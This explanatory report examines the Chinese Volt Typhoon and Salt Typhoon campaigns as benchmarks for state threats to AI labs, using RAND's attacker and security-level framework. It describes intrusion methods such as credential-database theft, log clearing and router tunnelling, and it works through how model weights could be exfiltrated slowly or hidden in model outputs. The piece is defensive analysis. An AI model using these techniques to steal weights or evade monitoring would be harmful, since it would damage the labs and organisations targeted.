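# Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon as benchmarks for state cyber threats to AI labs

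## How the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon intrusions worked

Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are two hacking groups that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state, and the names also refer to the groups' campaigns. Volt Typhoon, which became public in May 2023, maintained hidden access to the networks of US utilities, telecom carriers and transport operators. Salt Typhoon, which became public in 2024, spied on telephone users by breaking into phone companies.

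People who assess state attackers use Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon as benchmarks in AI security because the campaigns illustrate two threats to frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the best capability of the day. A hostile state might want to steal a lab's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that it can run the model without paying to train it. Or it might want access to the lab's systems so that it can sabotage the work later. Salt Typhoon is a documented case of a state stealing from large companies over a long period, and Volt Typhoon is a documented case of a state preparing to disrupt them.

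### Volt Typhoon

Microsoft published the first technical report on Volt Typhoon on 24 May 2023, alongside an advisory from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group wanted the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley 2026, *Major Cyber Incident*). In February 2024, after investigating break-ins at several victims, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI judged with high confidence that the group was prepositioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a network in order to disrupt it later (*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*). The confirmed victims were mostly in communications, energy,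 transportation and water, on the US mainland and in territories including Guam.

The intrusions follow a fairly regular pattern. Before breaking into a target, the operators study its network layout, its security, who administers it and how its users normally behave. The agencies think this research mainly helps the group stay hidden. In some cases the operators may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, since a login at night can set off an alert.

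They then enter through an edge device, a router, firewall or remote-access appliance that connects a private network to the internet. Often they exploit a publicly known flaw, using attack code that anyone can download. The agencies say the intruders are also skilled at finding and using zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know of before the vendor has found or fixed them. In one confirmed case, they probably got in through a firewall whose owner had not installed a patch. The firewall stored the login for a domain administrator account, which has control over the whole office network.

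From there the operators connect through the victim's own remote-access service, so their traffic resembles an employee's. They look for administrator credentials and use them to reach the domain controller, the server that checks logins across a Windows network. It holds a database of every account and its scrambled password. Windows locks the database file while the server is running, so the operators use an ordinary Windows backup function to take a snapshot of the disk and copy the database from that. They transfer the copy to their own machines and work out the passwords there, where the victim cannot see or limit the guessing. If that succeeds, they can use any account on the network. CISA and its partners therefore tell any organisation that finds the group in its network to assume that the entire domain is compromised.

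The operators need very little malware because they type commands by hand and use administrative tools already installed on the victim's system, a practice called living off the land. They also selectively clear logs. Defenders who scan for malicious files will find few, so they have to notice when a legitimate administrator account behaves slightly oddly. Many organisations have no record of normal behaviour to compare it with.

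In the last stage, the one that alarmed the agencies, operators tried the manufacturers' default passwords on industrial control equipment, the computers that run pumps, valves and switches. In some cases they already held stolen passwords that would have worked. At one water utility they spent nine months moving from a file server to the domain controller and then to a management server next to the control systems. They listed that server's saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. In one confirmed compromise they had entered a control system and could have entered a second.

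The agencies' case for calling this prepositioning rather than espionage starts with the choice of targets. Some victims were small organisations with limited security that served larger ones or important locations, and a water company has few secrets that an intelligence service would want to read. After taking passwords, the operators mostly went quiet, apart from continuing to learn the network. They kept footholds in some networks for at least five years, which puts the earliest entries around the start of 2019, well before the mid-2021 start date that Bamber and Shelley give. Passwords change, so an intruder who wants access years later has to keep stealing new ones. The operators probably took the password database from three domain controllers at one victim over four years, and they took it from another victim twice in nine months.

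In one case, CISA and its partners found that Volt Typhoon's operators had collected diagrams and manuals for control equipment and had probably sent them out of the network. Such documents are mainly useful to someone who plans to interfere with the equipment, which supports the claim that the group was building an option to disrupt it. That claim is still inferred from the group's behaviour, which is weaker evidence of whether anyone in Beijing had decided to use the option.

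China's embassy in Washington has repeatedly denied involvement and has often accused the United States of hacking in turn, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks*. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials tacitly admitted a role in the infrastructure hacks at a secret meeting with US officials in December 2024. If the report is accurate, the admission is better evidence than the public denials, though the account is second-hand and comes from one side of the meeting.

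The group also disguised where its connections came from by relaying them through the KV Botnet, a network of hacked small-office and home routers. These were mostly Cisco and NetGear models, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that many of the devices in such networks were so old that their makers no longer issued security patches. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the botnet by cutting the group's access to the routers. WaterISAC's *CISA and FBI Release Joint Statement as Volt Typhoon's Botnet Resurfaces* quoted Christopher Wray, then FBI director, as saying the malware had hidden steps to "find and prepare to destroy or degrade the civilian critical infrastructure" of the country. By the time it was published that November, the botnet was coming back.

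In the spring of 2025, Brett Leatherman, a senior FBI cyber official, said that Volt Typhoon had infected new devices after the takedown but had not fully rebuilt and was much less active than before (Nextgov/FCW, *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms*, 2025). Later findings suggest this was optimistic. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the group had been running a second system since late 2023, before the takedown, and relied on it more heavily afterwards. Researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the carrier Lumen Technologies, call this system Silent Train. It has no fixed set of devices. Instead, the operators link hacked devices into a chain in under two minutes, use it for about four hours on average, then dismantle it and clean up. The FBI may have based its assessment on the number of infected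 routers and missed the group's move to these temporary relays, which are much harder to count.

The group used Silent Train to exploit more than 27 classes of device and run several zero-day campaigns, some against the central consoles companies use to manage their whole networks. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors, universities, IT firms, utilities and carriers. Its lead researcher, Michael Horka, told Kapko that these observations are incomplete. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Energy Department facilities were also affected.

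### Salt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon used edge devices mainly to reach the office computers behind them, while Salt Typhoon often stayed in the routers, because a telephone company's valuable data passes through them.

The fullest official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*, which agencies from twelve other countries co-signed in August 2025. The agencies avoid the commercial name, and the activity they describe only partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, so some of the methods below may belong to related groups. They date the activity to at least 2021 and link it to at least three Chinese companies, Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, which supply cyber products and services to China's military and Ministry of State Security.

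The hackers got in through flaws that were already public, one of them dating from 2018, and through other avoidable weaknesses. Some routers still accepted "cisco" as both username and password. As of August 2025, the agencies had seen no zero-days in this activity. But they said they still didn't know how the hackers first got into many victims' networks, so that finding covers only the intrusions investigators could reconstruct.

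Once the intruders controlled a router, they changed its settings to keep their access. They added their own addresses to its list of permitted addresses, opened extra remote-access ports and built tunnels to carry their traffic. On some Cisco models they worked inside a small Linux environment that the router can run alongside its main software and that administrators seldom watch. Several of these changes made their activity appear in the logs to come from inside the network. This is also living off the land, but with router features instead of Windows tools. It works well on these routers because carriers often find them hard to monitor, as CISA noted when it released the advisory.

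The intruders could then use a compromised router to get the passwords for others. Most carrier routers can record the traffic passing through them for troubleshooting, and the intruders used this feature to capture administrators' logins. In at least one case, the key needed to decrypt those logins was stored in the router's configuration and only weakly disguised. The intruders also redirected routers' login checks to a machine they controlled, so that it would receive the passwords administrators entered.

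The hackers also moved between companies. Carriers link their networks to each other and to large customers, and each side tends to trust traffic from the other. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the intruders used these trusted connections to pass from one network into the next, and broke into devices regardless of who owned them, because a router at a company they weren't targeting could still give them access to one they were. The direct links between carriers were also useful for exfiltration (moving stolen data out of the victim's network), because carriers often put few restrictions on them and stolen data is a small share of the traffic at a busy connection point.

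Some of the neighbouring networks were Chinese. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Stranger Pings* (August 2026) documented that China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom still had a large presence in the United States after regulators had denied or revoked their licences. DiMolfetta's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) reported that one of the networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. On its own this is weak evidence of complicity, because internet traffic crosses whatever networks lie between its two ends.

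By the end of 2024, Salt Typhoon was known to have breached nine American carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. Tucker (2024), in *A 9th telecoms firm has been hit*, reported the White House's confirmation of the ninth, and nine remains the usual figure. The FBI has also given figures of more than 200 US organisations and 80 countries, but these are not counts of breached carriers. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cites them for the organisations and countries the group targeted.

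In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said the hackers had taken three kinds of material: customers' call records, the private communications of a limited number of people mainly in government or politics, and information that carriers had gathered under court orders for law enforcement. The call records were by far the broadest category, covering the dates, times and recipients of calls and texts for a large number of customers. The hackers obtained the audio of calls and the content of texts from far fewer people, Fortune (2024) reported. They also targeted Donald Trump's phone during the 2024 presidential campaign.

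To get the court-ordered material, the hackers went to lawful-intercept systems, which carriers use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Leatherman confirmed to Nextgov/FCW that they had reached these systems at some carriers, and said that the systems sometimes handle national security work as well as criminal investigations. A foreign intelligence service that can read a list of wiretaps learns whom American investigators are watching, possibly including its own agents.

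US officials have openly said that some of these intrusions were easy. Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser, said that a single administrator account at one carrier had access to more than 100,000 routers, so the hackers gained the same access when they took it over, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In December 2024, CISA and the FBI advised carriers to keep logs, list the devices they own and change default passwords. In February 2026, Michael Machtinger, an FBI deputy assistant director, said that foreign intelligence agencies do use zero-days against well-defended systems, but "it is not what we saw in Salt Typhoon," according to CyberScoop's *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are 'still very much ongoing'* (2026).

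The government had some warning too. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a study that CISA commissioned in 2022 and withheld for four years. The study found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's telephone networks. Senator Ron Wyden argues that if CISA had published the study, Congress could have imposed security standards in time to prevent the hacks. That is hard to establish. One of the weaknesses in the study was SS7, an old protocol that carriers use to exchange signalling. Former officials told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break in. Mandatory standards might still have helped if they had also covered patches and passwords.

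### The dispute over eviction

Investigators began work on Salt Typhoon in late spring 2024. That December, US officials confirmed for the first time that the hackers still had access and said they did not yet know the full extent of the intrusions, as Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported. But by the end of the month, AT&T said it saw no activity by state hackers in its networks, and Verizon said it had contained the incident, according to Total Telecom.

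The FBI's position in 2025 lay between the two. Leatherman told Nextgov/FCW that the hackers were largely contained, but that the bureau was waiting for the carriers to say whether the hackers had been fully removed. In a later interview, CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*, Leatherman described them as "dormant" and "locked into the location they're in", but did not treat the matter as closed. Leatherman also played down the usual contrast between the two Typhoons, arguing that hackers who have access for spying can also use it for destruction.

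In December 2025 Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, went further, saying "I believe they're still inside," according to Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government* (2025). He added that intelligence agencies were giving conflicting assessments, and that some had seen no recent evidence of data leaving the networks. The agencies may disagree partly about how much that lack of evidence shows. It is much less reassuring with an intruder that deletes logs and hides its traffic in the flow between carriers than it would be with one that is easy to detect.

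After the hack, AT&T and Verizon both hired Mandiant, a security company, to assess their networks. Both carriers acknowledge that the assessments exist, and these might settle the question, but they are not public. Cantwell asked the carriers and then Mandiant for them, but did not receive them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks* reproduces a letter of 3 February 2026 in which Cantwell wrote that the carriers had apparently stepped in to stop Mandiant from cooperating, and called for a hearing with their chief executives. CyberScoop's *Cantwell claims telecoms blocked release of Salt Typhoon report* covered the accusation that month. Without the assessments, the carriers' assurances rest on their word. Withholding them does not show that the hackers are still in the networks, since a company might keep a list of its own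 weaknesses private for legal or security reasons.

Removing the intruders completely is difficult even when the victim is trying to. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that the intruders keep several ways into each network and often break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them. Closing one entrance may alert them, so the agencies suggest mapping the whole intrusion first and then closing every entrance at once. T-Mobile had an easier time because it caught the hackers early. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how, after months of looking for suspicious activity, the company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable.

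In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission adopted measures that might have forced some outside checking of carriers' security. They would have made carriers legally responsible for protecting their networks against interception and required them to certify their security plans every year. The commission reversed the measures in November 2025, arguing that the legal analysis behind them was flawed and the requirements ineffective.

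## How AI security writers grade state attackers

Writers on AI security mostly grade state attackers on a five-step scale. The research organisation RAND introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on how frontier labs could protect their models from theft. The report sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A lab at SL3 should be able to stop attacks up to OC3.

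RAND looked only at the theft or copying of model weights. It chose weights partly because they hold the result of all the computing power, data and research that went into a model. They are also easier to guard than a lab's ideas, because they take up terabytes and most people who use a model never need to copy the whole file. Because RAND left sabotage aside, a high security level doesn't guarantee protection against an intruder like Volt Typhoon, whose apparent aim was disruption, although many of the same defences would help.

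### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the others worked in national security or the security industry. From these interviews and published cases, RAND compiled nine categories of attack vectors, 38 in all, that could bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. They range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to seizing a data centre by military force. RAND included a vector if someone had used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

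The experts then estimated how feasible each attack was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is roughly the chance that a single operation, run by the most capable attacker in that grade, would succeed against an average tech company with basic security. Success means making progress towards the weights, so an attacker with a score of 5 might still fail to get them. The scores are approximate because most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore estimated where opinion centred, and discarded claims that known cases contradicted.

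Finally, RAND matched defences to attackers. If an attack scores above 1 for a grade of attacker, the security level with the same number should include protection against it. Eight of the 38 attacks score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals could reasonably ignore them. RAND then revised the levels over several rounds with the experts, so the levels don't follow mechanically from the scores.

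RAND expects capable states to have a large supply of zero-days. Chinese law requires people who find software flaws to report them to the state before telling the vendor, so RAND expects the Chinese government to know of most flaws reported from China before anyone patches them. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty can break the monitoring software too.

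### The five grades

The grades apply to operations, and one state can run operations of several grades. Even a capable hacking group counts as OC2 when it makes a low-priority attempt. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reprint the original definitions, which set these upper limits:

| Grade | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
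|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100, with varied expertise | A year | $10 million |
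| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion |

The OC3 figures describe outside groups. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill but already has access. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same.

At OC4 and OC5, attackers can also draw on state powers such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. An OC5 operation has infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND thinks the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. Whether a lab needs to prepare for OC4 or OC5 therefore depends largely on how badly a state wants its models.

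RAND's SL1 and SL2 defences are ordinary good practice, which SL2 applies across the whole company. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and restricts which people and software can access the weights. At SL4, the most important protections can't rely on software alone. Hardware has to limit how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights, and an attacker has to get through four independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers. It also requires a network with no outside connection, except for models in production use.

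RAND also claims less for its highest security level, SL5. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and thought labs would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

RAND cited the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment of February 2023 for the judgement that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of critical infrastructure in the United States. RAND concluded that the security requirements and resources in those sectors do not reliably stop foreign states. People now make a similar argument from Volt Typhoon, but the assessment came out before Microsoft disclosed the group. RAND's main chapters and its catalogue of past attacks do not name Volt Typhoon, and Salt Typhoon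 became public only after the report. RAND's inference is strong for a lab that plans to meet the same standards as a power company, but weaker for one that spends far more on security than a typical utility does.

### Where the experts disagreed

The upper end of the scale, which is the part that matters for states, is also the least certain. RAND found much more agreement among the experts about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely over break-ins, human spies and tampering with suppliers. They also differed widely over two specific techniques: large-scale use of zero-days, and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a machine's electrical emissions, sound or power use.

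They disagreed more deeply over defences. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also argued over whether labs must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer, and whether limiting how fast data can leave a system is useful or merely obstructive. RAND tried to compromise between these views in SL4 and SL5, and a lab that met every requirement could not be confident that its defences would work.

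More public evidence might not settle the matter. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, anyone who grades states by their known operations will underestimate them. The experts' claim is plausible, since an operation has to be discovered before it can enter the public record, but outsiders can't check how many attacks are missing.

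The budgets also need careful reading. RAND warns that one more operation costs a state much less than the tools behind it did, because the state can reuse tools it has already paid for. Nevo, who led the RAND study, expects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will make poorly resourced attackers increasingly capable. A team with an OC3 budget could then do some of what took an OC4 team in 2024, and the table would make attackers look weaker than they are.

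### How hard a state would try

If the grade depends on priority, grading the threat to an AI lab requires knowing how much priority a state would give the lab. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, addressed this in June 2024 in the security chapter of Situational Awareness, his essay series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

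Aschenbrenner begins by listing what attackers have already done: hacked iPhones knowing only the phone number, got into an atomic weapons programme that was cut off from the internet, altered Google's source code and taken 22 million security clearance files from the US government. The chapter doesn't mention Volt Typhoon, which was public by then, or Salt Typhoon, which was not. Many of the examples also appear in RAND's catalogue, and Aschenbrenner recommends RAND's report as the best public resource on the subject. The list is good evidence that each technique has worked somewhere, but weaker evidence that a state could combine them against a particular lab, because it leaves out failed attempts and, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges, "less advanced actors" carried out some of the attacks.

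Aschenbrenner writes that once governments understand what AGI would mean, AI will become the "#1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world". He thinks labs should then expect attackers with billions of dollars, thousands of staff and perhaps special forces, which is more than RAND assumes even for OC5. In the chapter's worst case, China steals a model that can do AI research just before such models start to improve very quickly. China could then use it to automate its own research, and the American lead would vanish.

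Aschenbrenner offers little direct evidence for this forecast of how governments will behave. He also writes that the Chinese leadership had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI. For the time being, labs only had to keep ahead of ordinary economic espionage, which he thought private companies could probably do if they tried. Quantitative trading firms, for example, keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

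Aschenbrenner concludes, however, that only government help could protect the weights against an all-out effort. The chapter cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China would probably succeed in stealing them even after a private crash programme, and that getting the odds below ten percent would take something close to a government project. A single anonymous estimate is thin support for such a large conclusion. The government's own record is also poor, as the stolen clearance files on Aschenbrenner's list show, and the chapter concedes that it is imperfect. The better argument is that a government has powers companies lack. It can vet employees intensively and threaten to imprison anyone who leaks, and its agencies have long experience of state attackers. RAND had reached a milder version of the same view, that SL5 would probably require government assistance.

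Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that strict security would slow American labs. A lab that accepts a ten percent slowdown alone may fall behind its competitors, so no lab wants to go first. But if all of them accepted it, the country would keep most of its lead instead of losing it to theft. This argument holds only if theft would wipe out the lead, which again depends on how hard other states try and whether they can use what they steal.

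### Where the labs stood

Knowing the likely attacker is only useful alongside an estimate of the labs' defences. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) tried to estimate these defences for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop through that year. It keeps RAND's budgets and team sizes but turns RAND's estimate of capacity for OC4 operations into a count. RAND wrote that the top cyber nations are able to run more than 100 such operations a year, while Dean's table has over 100 taking place per year globally.

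The larger change is to the definition of security. In Dean's version, a lab reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching grade from stealing its weights in under two months. RAND had used words like "likely" and "plausibly", so the 95% figure makes the levels easier to argue about and, at the top, much harder to reach. The time limit makes them easier to reach. Dean added it to set how fast an attacker would have to move the data out, which makes sense if models go out of date quickly. But the attackers in Dean's table work for a year at OC4 and for several years at OC5, and Volt Typhoon kept some of its footholds for at least five years. A lab could pass the two-month test and still lose its weights to someone who copied them slowly, though by then the model might no longer be at the frontier.

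Dean estimated that at the end of 2024 labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for protecting weights because of the risk from insiders. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at these companies worked with the weights in their daily research. Dean thought Google might have been at level 3. These are outside estimates, and they are hard to reconcile with what Aschenbrenner had written six months earlier, that Google DeepMind admitted to being at the lowest of its own five levels, which it had matched to RAND's. Google is unlikely to have climbed two levels in half a year, so either the two writers were measuring different things or one of them was wrong.

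Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at AI security workshops. They largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and that companies would need government help to reach SL5. People who attend such workshops probably take the threat more seriously than most of their profession, so the polls are weaker evidence than a broad survey would be. In the scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and the United States takes about a year to get from SL3 to SL5 even though the government makes it a top priority.

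### Beyond the theft of weights

A state that learns how a lab made its model weights does not have to steal them. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought this was the more urgent danger. He estimated that a lab's algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind its models, could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide some evidence that such insights are valuable. They found that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

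Insights are also much smaller than weights. Dean scores a lab on whether it can prevent an attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of its ten most important kilobytes of insights from the past month, and compares this with moving two terabytes of weights. Dean calls the difference about a millionfold, but two terabytes is about two billion times one kilobyte. An employee could memorize a kilobyte. Dean supposes that half a percent of the staff with access to the best insights were compromised, roughly the rate of spies among the Manhattan Project's key employees. In a group of 1,000, that would be five people.

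Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to insights by consulting 20 experts, beginning with a workshop in May 2025. They list 44 attack vectors in RAND's nine categories. Six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, recruiting or questioning former employees, and drawing information out of researchers in conversation. The experts were most worried about human sources. They rated several methods, including social engineering and the use of exposed passwords, as feasible even for an OC1 amateur. A state has more ways to get a lab's insights than an amateur does, but it may not need them, so an attacker's grade is a weaker guide to the danger to insights than to the danger to weights.

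Stolen weights work as soon as someone runs them, but stolen insights, such as a training method, are useful only to an organisation with enough computing power and skilled engineers to apply them. China has such organisations, and they could use a good method on one model after another. Protecting insights at the highest level would be very disruptive for a lab. The measures include restricting travel, banning remote work, providing living quarters on site and barring anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive research areas. The experts again disagreed about the upper levels. Most of those from intelligence thought that shielded rooms and similar physical measures were essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

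*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard for SL5, added sabotage to the framework in March. It repeats RAND's description of an OC5 operation almost word for word, but extends protection from the secrecy of labs' models to their integrity and availability, which covers attackers who plant a backdoor through the training data or disable the system. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but this does not imply that they endorse the contents.

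Thiergart and colleagues would put a lab's research on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in smaller enclaves within it, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data could leave. Copying a model would then be very slow, even for an intruder who had defeated every other defence. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, which they acknowledge might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* covers running a finished model at SL5, and proposes purpose-built facilities with links that carry data in only one direction.

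The draft standard leaves some of the hardest problems open. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. The group is also unsure whether any encryption equipment can protect long-distance links from the most capable states, or whether companies can vet their own employees well enough without the government's legal powers and information.

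## What the two campaigns imply for theft and sabotage of AI models

Writers who warn that China could steal from an AI lab seldom discuss either Typhoon in detail. The clearest use of the evidence is in The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion essay about models that labs are still testing or keep for their own research. The essay argues that China has strong reasons to steal these models. As evidence that its hackers have the means, it cites breaches at Microsoft, the State Department and US telecom companies, the last so severe that US officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. The essay doesn't describe how the hackers got in, which would be a better guide to their ability than the severity of the breaches, because even a simple attack can cause great losses.

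*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by Gladstone AI, cites the "infiltration of major U.S. broadband providers", probably Salt Typhoon, in a footnote supporting lab employees' fears of espionage. Its main conclusion, that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, rests on a different source, a former defence official with long counterintelligence experience who was one of more than 100 specialists interviewed for the report. The official may well be right, but outsiders can't examine the reasons for the assessment.

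Other writers reach similar conclusions without mentioning either campaign. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, thinks Chinese intelligence is very likely targeting the labs, but relies heavily on Harris and Harris, so the two are not independent sources. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, cites a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft from 1995 to 2024, and says the United States failed to protect its assets in every case. Because the catalogue covers severe thefts, it leaves out failed attempts and can't show how often defenders succeed.

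The Typhoons could support three separate claims about the threat to labs: that China will spend years on a target, that its hackers are highly skilled, and that large American companies can't keep them out.

### Patience, skill and weak defences

Both campaigns lasted for years, which is good evidence that the intruders were patient. A power company's network is worth about as much to a saboteur in the fifth year as in the first, and a wiretap system produces new secrets every day, but an AI model loses value once a better one exists. An intruder at a lab would still benefit from staying if they wanted access to each new model. Labs should therefore expect intruders who try to stay, although the campaigns don't show how highly Beijing ranks AI labs among its targets.

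Both groups were good at hiding, and Volt Typhoon also used zero-days, but they often got in using only a known flaw or a default password. A sensible attacker saves a zero-day when an easier method will work, because each use gives defenders a chance to find and fix the flaw. So these intrusions, which succeeded against weak defences, show only the minimum that Chinese hackers can do. A lab that fixed every weakness Salt Typhoon exploited might still be vulnerable to the same hackers.

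The public record is also incomplete, as many of the experts RAND interviewed pointed out. Anyone who judged China by its publicly known operations in 2022 would have missed Volt Typhoon, which had entered some networks about three years earlier. The operations still missing are probably more skilful on average than the known ones, since they have stayed hidden.

As organisations, both groups fit OC4 on RAND's scale, the level for standard operations by leading state groups. The grades here are estimates from RAND's definitions, not RAND's own. Both groups had state backing, and at least Volt Typhoon had a large supply of hacked devices to relay its traffic. They worked for longer than the year that OC4 allows, but they spread the work over hundreds of targets, so the attack on a typical victim probably involved far fewer than 100 people and much less than $10 million. Many individual break-ins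 used methods within reach of an OC2 or OC3 attacker. The public accounts describe nothing that would require the expertise of an OC5 operation.

To withstand these groups at their best, a lab would therefore need about SL4. The campaigns are weaker evidence that a lab needs SL5, because that depends on what a state would do against the few targets it cares about most. The campaigns also suggest that stopping at SL3 is risky. Intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that states often train or back criminal groups, which can then use methods that analysts associate with states. State and company activity can also be hard to separate, as the three Chinese suppliers linked to Salt Typhoon show.

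Salt Typhoon showed that large American companies can fail to keep Chinese hackers out. The campaign is poor evidence of how often they fail, because the count of nine breached carriers leaves out any that repelled the group, and T-Mobile caught its intruders early. Carriers are also unusual companies because they run huge networks with a lot of old equipment and have to connect to their competitors. A lab, by contrast, can keep its most valuable files in a few places on newer machines.

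But labs can neglect basic security too. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about a flaw that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. The researcher said the company knew about both flaws for months without fixing them. This is one person's account, from before April 2025, but it resembles what officials found at the carriers.

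In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have started on SL4, while others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and knows the labs' security teams, but the estimate was informal because labs don't publish their levels. If the estimate was right, most labs in May 2025 were one or two levels short of what they needed to defend against a determined group like Volt Typhoon.

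### Getting the weights out

Stealing a model differs from both campaigns in how much data the thief must move. Volt Typhoon took passwords and some technical documents, which is very little data. Salt Typhoon may have taken far more in call records, but the hackers could hide them in the traffic between carriers. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and a thief needs nearly all of it, because a fragment of the weights doesn't work as a smaller model.

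Dean's forecast assumed a model of two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The rate at which an intruder would have to send it out depends on how long the intruder can wait:

| Time to copy 2 terabytes | Constant rate needed | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 185 megabits per second | 2 terabytes |
| 60 days | 3.1 megabits per second | 33 gigabytes |
| 1 year | 0.5 megabits per second | 5.5 gigabytes |
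| 5 years | 0.1 megabits per second | 1.1 gigabytes |

Even the 60-day rate is lower than that of a typical high-definition video stream, so an alarm for unusually large transfers could miss the theft. A hard limit on outgoing traffic works better. If the machines holding the weights could send only 0.01 megabits per second in total, copying the weights out would take about 50 years. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would still need more than 12 years.

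The limit has to cover every exit and hold against an intruder with an administrator's password, which Volt Typhoon was good at getting. Such an intruder could raise a limit set in software, so there is good reason to put it in hardware, as RAND's SL4 and the draft SL5 standard both specify.

Tight limits on outgoing data suit a research network better than a public service. A model that answers a billion requests a day with two kilobytes of text each sends out two terabytes daily, as much data as its own weights contain. An intruder could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *America's Endangered AI* describes a possible defence from research at Harvard and Stanford, in which the operator reruns a small sample of requests on a trusted, isolated system and investigates any answers that differ from what the model should have produced. RAND has a stricter design for SL5 data centres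 that run finished models. RAND thinks companies could build these centres now with proven technology, but their limited connectivity and fixed software would make them unsuitable for most uses.

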